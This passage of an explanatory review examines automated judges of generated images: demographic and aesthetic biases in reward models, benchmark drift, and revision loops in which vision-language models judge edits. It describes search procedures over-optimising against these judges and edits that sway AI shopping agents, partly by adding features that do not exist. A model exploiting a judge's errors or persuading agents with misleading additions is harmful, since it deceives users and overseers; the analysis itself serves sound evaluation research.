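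Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, another judge that uses a vision-language model's probability of "Yes" as its score, ranked White people above Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones. For prompts about occupations, the differences between scores for pictures of men and women followed the share of women in each job in the United States. The differences were smaller when the picture included a uniform or workplace, perhaps because these gave better evidence of the occupation.

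Random search can amplify small differences of this kind. Suppose half of a generator's pictures show group A and half show group B. The pictures of both groups are equally good, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, but the judge adds 0.3 points for group A. A picture of group A then outscores a picture of group B 58% of the time, and group A wins about 68% of random searches over 96 pictures. The rates in the experiments come from gradient ascent, so they don't apply to random search.

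### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

A judge can also score an image by what most people like instead of what the prompt requested. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 ordinary captions. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four features that people usually dislike, such as blur, darkness, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Ten generators made pictures from both the original and the rewritten prompts, and the judges scored both pictures in each pair against the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, decided which picture fitted that prompt better, and its answers agreed strongly with people's on a sample the team checked.

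| Judge | Higher score for the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which weren't trained on human preferences, did best. This suggests that the rewritten prompts weren't too hard for small models to interpret. HPSv3 did worse than chance. For example, when a prompt asked for a barely visible bus in a dim, oppressive street, HPSv3 gave the ordinary picture 14.56 and the gloomy one 11.89. The unattractive picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so the test mostly measures whether a judge will ever score such a picture higher, and a judge that always favoured ugly pictures would also have done well.

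Tests with facial expressions gave similar results. Guo and colleagues edited faces to look happy, sad, angry or afraid, then had the judges score them against a prompt for one of the negative emotions. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. ImageReward scored the correct face higher in 55% of cases, and BLIP did so in 96%.

Real art also scored poorly. Ordinary pictures from Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, with a standard deviation of 3.0, while Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2. About 10,000 artworks from a research collection scored significantly lower than AI-made pictures, and on some judges they scored lower than the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. Deliberately unconventional photographs by professionals ranked below the output of many AI models on HPSv3.

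One could defend the low scores as accurate predictions of average taste. HPSv3 was trained to predict which picture most people would choose, and most people may well choose a polished landscape over *The Scream*. Guo and colleagues accept that the low scores reflect the judges' training rather than a technical failure. They object to the aim of that training, because it puts the majority's taste above the wishes of the person using the generator. They also point out that Nano Banana can make both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures, so a system needn't give up one to provide the other.

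The reply is more convincing for the paintings than for the prompts. A low score for a Munch painting is an error only if annotators would have preferred it, and the experiment didn't ask them. But target quality includes fit to the prompt, which the judge had received. Someone who asks for a blurred photograph and gets a sharp one has a worse result, however attractive it is.

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* objects to average taste on historical grounds. A judge trained on Parisian preferences of the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score, and would have been "right about then, wrong about history". This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes generators will produce new kinds of art, though it matters less to a user who wants a pleasant picture today.

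### Can the judge tell what is in the picture?

Su and colleagues tested judges' visual reasoning, by which they mean recognising objects, positions and numbers, not writing out an argument before giving a score. Each question pairs one picture with a correct and an incorrect caption, so the picture's beauty can't affect the answer. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were close to chance on several tests of position and counting.

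HPSv3 did better than these older judges but worse than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The base model got 83% on a test in which the two captions arrange the same things differently, and 97% on a test of positions. After training on human preferences, HPSv3 got 67% and 86%. The training made it better at predicting people's choices, from 57% to 67%, but worse at checking what the picture shows. Changing fewer of the model's weights, or averaging the old and new weights, didn't prevent the drop in scores on the two tests.

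Su and colleagues trace the problem to the training pairs. They split the score into two parts:

score(picture, prompt) = looks(picture) + match(picture, prompt)

Here "looks" is the picture's average score over all prompts. In an ordinary training pair, two different pictures share a prompt, so the judge can often pick the winner by looks alone. If the pair instead consists of one picture with two captions, looks cancels out:

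score(picture, caption 1) − score(picture, caption 2) = match(picture, caption 1) − match(picture, caption 2)

The team made 37,444 such pairs from existing data, for instance by swapping two objects' colours or changing a count by one. They mixed these with ImageReward's training comparisons and trained a model with only 2 billion parameters. It predicted people's choices about as well as HPSv3 (66.3% against 66.8%) and was much better at recognising what the pictures contained.

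The new judge also improved random search. With 50 candidates from SD-Turbo, its choices scored 64.5% on GenEval, compared with 62.4% for the next-best judge. With FLUX-schnell, the scores were 78.1% and 75.7%. The judge's extra training pairs covered the same skills that GenEval tests, so these gains don't show whether it picks more beautiful images. The gains also depend on how reliable GenEval is.

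### Scores that drift as generators improve

GenEval's detector and colour classifier agreed with people on 83% of pictures when the benchmark came out in 2023. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators and more than 23,000 human annotations. The table shows the percentage of pictures that GenEval and people counted as correct.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
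|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval rates the newer generators too low, by almost 18 points in the worst case. It also gets their order wrong, placing Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image although people rank it first. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check, in which GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong.

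GenEval's detector was trained on photographs in which a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. It may mistake a bare table seen from the side for a bench, even in a good picture. GenEval's position check can also reject a suitcase correctly placed under a table, because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap too much.

Drift of this kind differs from overfitting because it happens without any search and makes scores too low. But the detector's errors would still bias a search guided by it toward tables that look like those in the old photographs and away from equally correct ones that don't. Su and colleagues compared their judges on the same generators, so a uniform underestimate wouldn't affect the ranking. Leads of about 2 points are small beside errors of 10 or more, though, and people's verdicts would be more convincing.

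Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't stop the drift. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three generations of the Qwen model, and each agreed less with people about pictures from generators released after it. Their alternative, Soft-TIFA, asks a separate question about each object, attribute, count and relation in the prompt, then combines the n probabilities of a correct answer:

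score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If three requirements have a probability of 0.95 and a fourth has 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.74 but their geometric mean is 0.54, so one clear failure lowers the score substantially. Soft-TIFA scored a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, and its agreement with people fell less on newer generators. Its scores can still be too high. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average of 44.6, while people found only 31.0% of the pictures fully correct.

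### Would a larger or more careful judge solve the problem?

Larger judges have fairly consistently performed better. In Hu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 50% with 7 billion parameters to 59% with 72 billion, and the strongest commercial models did better than every judge trained on human choices. When Hu and colleagues had seven vision-language models each pick the best of eight candidate images, the more accurate models chose better ones (the correlation was above 0.8). Having GPT-5 choose raised FLUX's score on another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, from 73% to 79%. Larger judges were also more robust to over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments with text.

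However, a search over eight candidates is too short to reveal much over-optimisation, and the benchmark's own metrics graded the winners. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* had people check the results, and its evidence is less favourable. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times as large as the model that picked the pictures, overrated the same wrong winners. It underestimated the trained generator's lead over the selected pictures, as measured by people, by 4.9 points (95% interval 1.3 to 8.7). A larger model from the same family may therefore be a poor held-out judge.

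A judge's training can matter more than its size. HPSv3 is much larger than BLIP but did far worse on the deliberately ugly pictures, while the ratings from Qwen3-VL-235B, which is larger still, were close to people's. The 2-billion-parameter judge from Su and colleagues chose better pictures than the 7-billion-parameter HPSv3.

There is less evidence on whether extra reasoning helps. Su and colleagues didn't test judges that write out their reasoning before scoring. Hu and colleagues tried a simpler way to use more computing, asking each model the same question up to nine times and taking the majority answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 71.3% to 72.5%, other GPT and Gemini models gained about as little, and Qwen3-VL didn't improve at all. If a judge had an independent 71% chance of being right each time, nine votes would raise its accuracy to about 92%. The tiny gain means these models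 mostly repeat their mistakes on the same pictures, and a search can exploit repeated mistakes much more easily than random ones.

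## Loops in which a vision-language model judges each revision

A vision-language model can give reasons for its choice between two pictures. If it passes over a hotel photograph because the lobby looks dark and empty, a language model can turn that complaint into an instruction, such as "add warm lamps and a few guests", and an editing model can carry it out. Hill-climbing then works through words instead of noise:

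1. Show the judge the current best picture and a revised one. Ask which is better and what the loser lacks.
2. Keep the winner.
3. Have a language model write a new edit instruction that answers the criticism.
4. Have an image editor apply the instruction to the winner, and return to step 1.

Like a derivative, the criticism suggests a direction for the next change, so the program doesn't have to try changes at random. Commercial models also provide criticism, but not derivatives. However, because each edit builds on the last, the loop can stray further than random search from the generator's usual pictures.

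### Three ways to revise an instruction

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) built three loops of this kind to find out what influences vision-language models' choices between pictures. The four tasks were buying a product, buying a house, hiring a job candidate and booking a hotel, each with 100 starting pictures. The house pictures showed homes of similar price, and the candidates were synthetic people. Google's Nano Banana made the edits, and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in all three loops.

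For comparison, the team made a "zero-shot" version of each picture, using one general instruction to make it more appealing while keeping the hotel, house, person or product the same. The loops then added more specific instructions to that general instruction.

VisualTextGrad is the simplest:

1. Edit the current picture with the current instruction, with the original picture as a reference.
2. Have a language model criticise the instruction.
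3. Combine this criticism with that from recent rounds, rewrite the instruction and return to step 1. Stop after 30 rounds.

This loop never compares two pictures, and it returns the last one it made, regardless of quality. In the published steps, the critic receives the instruction and the object category but not the picture.

VisualFeedbackDescent is a true hill-climb:

1. Write a new instruction from the best one so far and the criticism collected since the last success.
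2. Apply it to the best picture so far.
3. Have the judge compare the two pictures, then compare them again in reverse order. If the answers conflict, repeat the check, up to three attempts in all.
4. If the new picture wins, make it the best picture and clear the list of criticisms. Otherwise add the latest criticism to the list.
5. Return to step 1. Stop after a set number of failures in a row, or after 30 rounds.

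Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO) is the team's own method:

1. Make two edited versions of the original.
2. Have three judges compare them in both orders. Count only the votes that stay the same when the order changes.
3. After at least 10 rounds, stop if the vote is close to even. Stop after 30 rounds in any case.
4. Write three new instructions that answer the criticism of the loser, and apply each one to the winner's picture.
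5. Pick the best of the three as the new challenger, and return to step 2.

All three judges are Gemini 3 Flash, given differently worded roles such as travel agent and travel advisor, so they probably share most of their errors.

Reversing the order catches a judge that favours whichever picture comes first, because such a judge contradicts itself. It doesn't catch a judge that sees no difference and answers at random. That judge picks the new picture both times in a quarter of checks, picks the old one both times in another quarter, and contradicts itself in the rest. If three contradictions leave the old picture in place, VisualFeedbackDescent accepts the new one with probability

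0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.44

Nearly half of all pointless revisions would then replace the current best.

VisualTextGrad always ran for 30 rounds, while VisualFeedbackDescent averaged 24.9 and CVPO 17.4. CVPO still made about 50 pictures per run, twice as many as VisualFeedbackDescent. When limited to one challenger per round, CVPO made fewer pictures than VisualFeedbackDescent and still beat it, though by a smaller margin.

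### The first edit and the later ones

Nine vision-language models compared the original, zero-shot and final versions of each picture in pairs. The team discarded a model's verdict if switching the order of the two images changed it. In a separate study, 64 people made 30 comparisons each. The table gives the share of its comparisons that each version won. Each version appears in two of the three pairings, so the shares in a row add up to about 1.5. The model figures are averages over the nine models.

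| Procedure | Models: original | Models: zero-shot | Models: final | People: original | People: zero-shot | People: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| CVPO | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In direct comparisons, people chose the final picture over the original about 74% of the time, so these loops didn't ruin the pictures as gradient ascent sometimes did.

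Most of this improvement came from the single zero-shot edit, which raised the share by about as much among people as among models. In all three loops, the later rounds raised it less among people than among models. CVPO's rounds added 15 points among models and 7 or 8 among people, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). VisualFeedbackDescent's added 20 points among models and 13 among people, and VisualTextGrad's added 10 among models and none among people. The human figures are too uncertain for the exact proportions to mean much.

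The gains also varied by task. With VisualFeedbackDescent, the share among people for house pictures rose from 0.46 for the zero-shot version to 0.75 for the final one, but pictures of products and job candidates hardly improved. VisualTextGrad's product pictures fell from 0.59 to 0.48. This could be chance, but such a decline would also be expected from a loop that never rejects a bad edit.

### Where people and models part company

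Cherep and colleagues then had another 50 people compare the final pictures from the three loops with one another. Each person made 32 comparisons. If the loops were evenly matched, each would score 0.50.

| Who chose | VisualTextGrad | VisualFeedbackDescent | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
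| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| People | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Every model put VisualTextGrad far behind the other two. People hardly distinguished the three, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They even ranked VisualTextGrad first for hotels and products.

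The human study was small, and the researchers say it can't detect small differences. It can still rule out large ones. CVPO led VisualTextGrad by about 1 point among human judges, and the published standard errors suggest a margin of roughly 6 points either way. Among model judges, its average lead was 51 points. A larger human study might find that people slightly prefer CVPO's images, but it would be very unlikely to find a lead close to that size.

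Part of the gap arises because the team discarded the model's verdicts that changed with the order of the pictures, but kept every human choice. Discarding those verdicts removes close calls and exaggerates the preferences that remain. If a model picks one picture 60% of the time, independently on each viewing, it will pick that picture twice in 36% of checks and the other one twice in 16%, so the preference will appear as 69%. The same filter would raise a human preference of 52% to only 54%, so it can't explain why people seemed indifferent.

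The judges scored CVPO much higher than VisualTextGrad, but people saw hardly any improvement, which looks like overfitting to the judges. There was no sign of over-optimisation in CVPO, since people liked its final images at least as well as the zero-shot ones.

Like a Bradley-Terry score, however, a win rate reflects how many judges prefer a picture, not how strongly. The nine models may share a mild preference, while people's tastes differ more. If half the participants love gold columns and velvet armchairs and the other half find them vulgar, the vote splits evenly even though nobody is indifferent. The distinction hardly matters for a service that makes one picture for everyone, but the extra rounds could be worthwhile for a single user whose taste happens to match the judge's.

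Gemini 3 Flash guided the loops, but five of the eight held-out judges also separated CVPO from VisualTextGrad by at least 55 points, close to Gemini 3 Flash's 62. The two Claude models slightly preferred VisualFeedbackDescent to CVPO, but they also rated VisualTextGrad much lower. Readable edits such as better lighting and smarter furniture transfer between models, unlike the Center for AI Safety's pixel static, so a judge from another company is much less likely to detect overfitting to these edits than to static.

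### What the edits changed

Cherep and colleagues had a model describe the visible differences between each original and its final version, then grouped the descriptions into themes. The three loops made much the same changes. They added plants, warm lamps, expensive furniture and well-dressed guests to hotels. Houses appeared at twilight with new lawns, patios and flower beds, and without power lines or parked cars. Job candidates appeared in suits, smiling, in front of offices. Products appeared in furnished rooms and gardens instead of on white backgrounds.

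Some of these changes go beyond presentation. A buyer may reasonably prefer a house with a swimming pool, but the pool in the edited picture may not exist. The researchers required each edit to preserve the original building, room, person or product, and checked this by asking people to match originals with final versions. Both raters mismatched only 11 of the 400 pairs, 10 of them pictures of people. Being recognisable is a loose standard, however, and the researchers acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance is fuzzy.

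In image generation, the equivalent failure would be a loop that adds attractive things nobody requested, such as a hotel pool. The obvious way to prevent this is to change the judge's question. These judges had to say which hotel they would book or which candidate they would hire. A judge that also receives the original prompt and has to check its requirements one by one would have a reason to reject unrequested additions.

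The recurring themes can also save computation. The team wrote CVPO's themes into a single instruction for each task and applied it in one edit. For hotels and houses, the results came close to those of the full loop, and for job candidates they were slightly better. These instructions also beat the zero-shot edit on new pictures in three of the four tasks.

Products were the exception, apparently because the same instruction doesn't suit both backpacks and beds. With separate instructions for each category, the distilled edit won 59% of comparisons and the zero-shot edit 56%, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). When pictures are this similar, a developer could run the loop on a sample, write down what worked and skip the search afterwards.

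### Evening out pictures before judging them

As a partial remedy, Cherep and colleagues tried normalisation. Before the judge compares two pictures, an editing model evens out features that shouldn't affect the decision, such as lighting and background. They tested one pass and three passes.

Three passes brought the models' choices between original and final pictures closer to even, but the models still chose the final pictures somewhat more often. Their answers also changed more often when the order of the two pictures was reversed, as expected if the pictures had become harder to tell apart. Part of the convergence came from changes to the originals, which took on features of the optimised pictures.

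Normalisation affected people in the same way. Another 40 participants compared pictures after three passes and chose the final version about 55% of the time, down from 74%. This suits the researchers' purpose, which is to stop sellers from swaying a shopping agent with flattering photographs. Normalisation is less suitable for reducing overfitting, which requires removing what only the judge likes while keeping what people like too. It removed a good deal of both. In a search for better lighting, evening out the lighting would erase the differences the judge needs to compare. Normalisation could still help a judge that only has to check content.

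### Drawings that peaked early

In several informal experiments, a single model drew an image, looked at the result and revised it. These experiments involved few drawings and no repeated runs, so they are best read as case reports. The models also drew with strokes or code, unlike ordinary image generators.

One such loop appears in TryAI's *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026). TryAI, a startup that sells access to AI models, gave four models a blank canvas and a set of simulated coloured pencils. Each model could choose a colour, width and pressure, draw strokes, smudge, erase, and view the canvas at any time. Each copied two paintings, the Mona Lisa and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and made five drawings from written prompts. The company describes such tests as deliberately loose, not as objective measures of capability.

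Whenever a model viewed its copy in progress, the program scored the canvas on structural similarity to the painting. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that in all eight scored runs, the finished drawing scored lower than the best earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash viewed its Mona Lisa 22 times and scored highest around the fifth view. An AI-written summary, Performance Golf's *Four AI Models Attempt to Draw the Mona Lisa and Other Artworks* (2026), gives that peak as 0.449 and the final score as 0.337. Claude Fable 5 viewed its copy 27 times, and its score hardly changed after the fifth view.

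All eight runs ended below their peak scores, but this is better evidence that later revisions didn't steadily help than that they did harm. If each run had 20 views and its scores varied at random with no trend, the last score would fall below the peak 95% of the time, and all eight runs would end below their peaks with a probability of about two in three (0.95^8). Gemini's fall of a quarter from its peak is stronger evidence of harm, though it is only one run.

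The measure itself may also penalise later stages of a drawing. Structural similarity compares matching patches of two pictures:

similarity = (2mm′ + c₁)(2v + c₂) / ((m² + m′² + c₁)(s² + s′² + c₂))

m and m′ are the average brightness of the two patches, s² and s′² are their variances, v is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The highest possible score is 1. Suppose the two patches have the same average brightness, the painting's patch has a variance of 1, the patch from a soft sketch has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.3. The score is then about 0.6/1.25, or 0.48. Adding crisp strokes in slightly the wrong places could raise the sketch's variance to 1 without changing the covariance, which would lower the score to about 0.6/2, or 0.30, even though a person might find the crisper drawing more like a portrait.

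The tools may explain some of the decline too. A model could erase an area or clear the whole page, but it couldn't restore an earlier version, so a model that spoiled a face had to redraw it or start again. Readers on Hacker News suggested that an undo tool might improve the results. They also objected that a single run per drawing can't separate skill from luck.

More reviewing also cost more without producing a better result. Claude Fable 5's seven drawings cost $160.58, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and TryAI preferred Sol's.

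### Pelicans on bicycles

The programmer Simon Willison has long tested language models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a code that describes shapes. Glaser (2025) turned this test into a loop in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*. Glaser prompted each model to convert its code to an image, look at the image, improve the code and continue until satisfied, without specifying what to improve.

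Glaser tested eight configurations using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they stopped after three to six versions. Claude Opus 4.1 made some sensible corrections, adding a chain between the pedals and the rear wheel and giving the pelican arms to hold the handlebars. Most of the others added details such as spokes, shadows and clouds but kept the arrangement of their first attempt, even when it was poor. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the arrangement substantially. GPT-5-Codex started with a stack of barely recognisable pelican parts and made it more elaborate. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, recalls a similar trial a few months earlier that produced surprisingly little improvement.

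These runs got stuck much like a hill-climb at a local optimum. Moving the pelican would have meant redrawing most of the picture, whereas adding a cloud took one line of code. A practical remedy, which also works for noise, is to start from several independent drafts and revise the best.

Extra detail doesn't necessarily make a drawing clearer. In Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), nine models drew 150 words and phrases each as SVG, and other models guessed what the pictures showed. The guessers' accuracy differed by only 4.4 percentage points between the drawings with the most elements and those with the fewest. DeepSeek used 222 elements to illustrate a Chinese idiom about a thief who covers his own ears while stealing a bell, and all seven guessers got it wrong. All seven recognised Gemini's much simpler version. The models drew each picture once, so the test doesn't measure revision,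 but it suggests that when a loop keeps adding elements, they often don't make the picture easier to recognise.

The same test shows a weakness in self-review. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini and Claude identified about 83% of their own drawings. MiniMax's model identified only 53% of its own, while other models scored 13 points higher on the same drawings. A model that can't recognise what it has drawn is a poor judge of how to fix it, so a different model may be a better judge.

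Newer models may revise more effectively. Glaser's *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle: Gemini 3 Pro* reports a ten-version run that Glaser considered the best so far. According to the model's own descriptions, the sixth version introduced incorrect motion lines, the code for the seventh omitted a planned helmet, and the tenth had both right.

### Keeping the best version

The simplest protection against late damage is to save every version and return the one with the highest score. VisualTextGrad and the drawing loops lacked this rule, and VisualFeedbackDescent and CVPO have it built in. With fixed numerical scores, the best score so far can never fall. The guarantee covers only that score, as this invented run shows:

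| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| People's rating | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The rule returns version 5, which people like least. In TryAI's test, the rule would have returned the copy with the highest structural similarity, which might have been a soft sketch rather than the drawing that people found most lifelike.

With pairwise comparisons, the rule doesn't guarantee progress even by the judge's standard. A judge may prefer image B to A, C to B, and A to C, so the loop can cycle through them while counting every step as an improvement. Comparing each new winner with the original image as well as with its predecessor would catch some of these cases.

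Random errors by the judge do more harm when good revisions are rare. Suppose one revision in five improves the picture, the rest make it worse, and the judge is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 revisions, the judge accepts 14 of the 20 improvements and 24 of the other 80, so 63% of the accepted revisions make the picture worse. If three such judges with independent errors all had to accept a revision, about three quarters of the accepted revisions would be improvements.

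A better safeguard is to use one judge to guide the revisions and a person or an independent judge to choose among the saved versions. Zhang and colleagues separated these roles in the same way with their classifiers. In the example, this could have led to version 3 being chosen. The nine models' agreement suggests that a person should make the final choice when versions contain appealing additions that nobody requested.

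A program can save the best version so far, let revisions continue from a flawed one for a few rounds, and still return the best one at the end. Gemini 3 Pro's pelican got its helmet through versions with wrong motion lines, and a strict hill-climb might have discarded those versions along with the helmet.

Stopping rules also depend on the judge, so they have the same limitation as the rule for keeping the best image. A near-even vote in CVPO shows that the judges no longer distinguish between the images, but it doesn't show that people's preference has peaked. A rule that stops after repeated failures can also stop too early. If each revision has a one-in-ten chance of success, five in a row will fail 59% of the time. In the human study, the first edit produced most of the improvement, so a user with little time could compare the first edit with the final picture and keep whichever looks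 better.

### Checks inside image products

People who build image tools have begun to divide the work in a similar way. *Creating SVGs with AI* (furstenheim) describes a set-up for making matching icons in which one agent judges the images and rewrites the prompt, and a second agent only makes the images. The set-up searches over prompts instead of edits, so each image is made from scratch and faults don't build up from one to the next.

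Some commercial generators now run part of this loop themselves. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), OpenAI's model can double-check its output and make up to eight images from one prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* advertises that the model's successor edits more reliably over several turns, which makes it easier for a user or an outside program to run the loop.

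Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana 🍌)* describes a "Thinking" process in Nano Banana Pro that is on by default and refines the composition before producing the final image. MindStudio's *What Is Gemini 3 Pro Image*, a blog post from a company that builds tools on such models, says that the process makes up to two interim images. Two drafts allow little over-optimisation, but the risk returns if a developer runs such a product in a further loop of 20 or 30 revisions.
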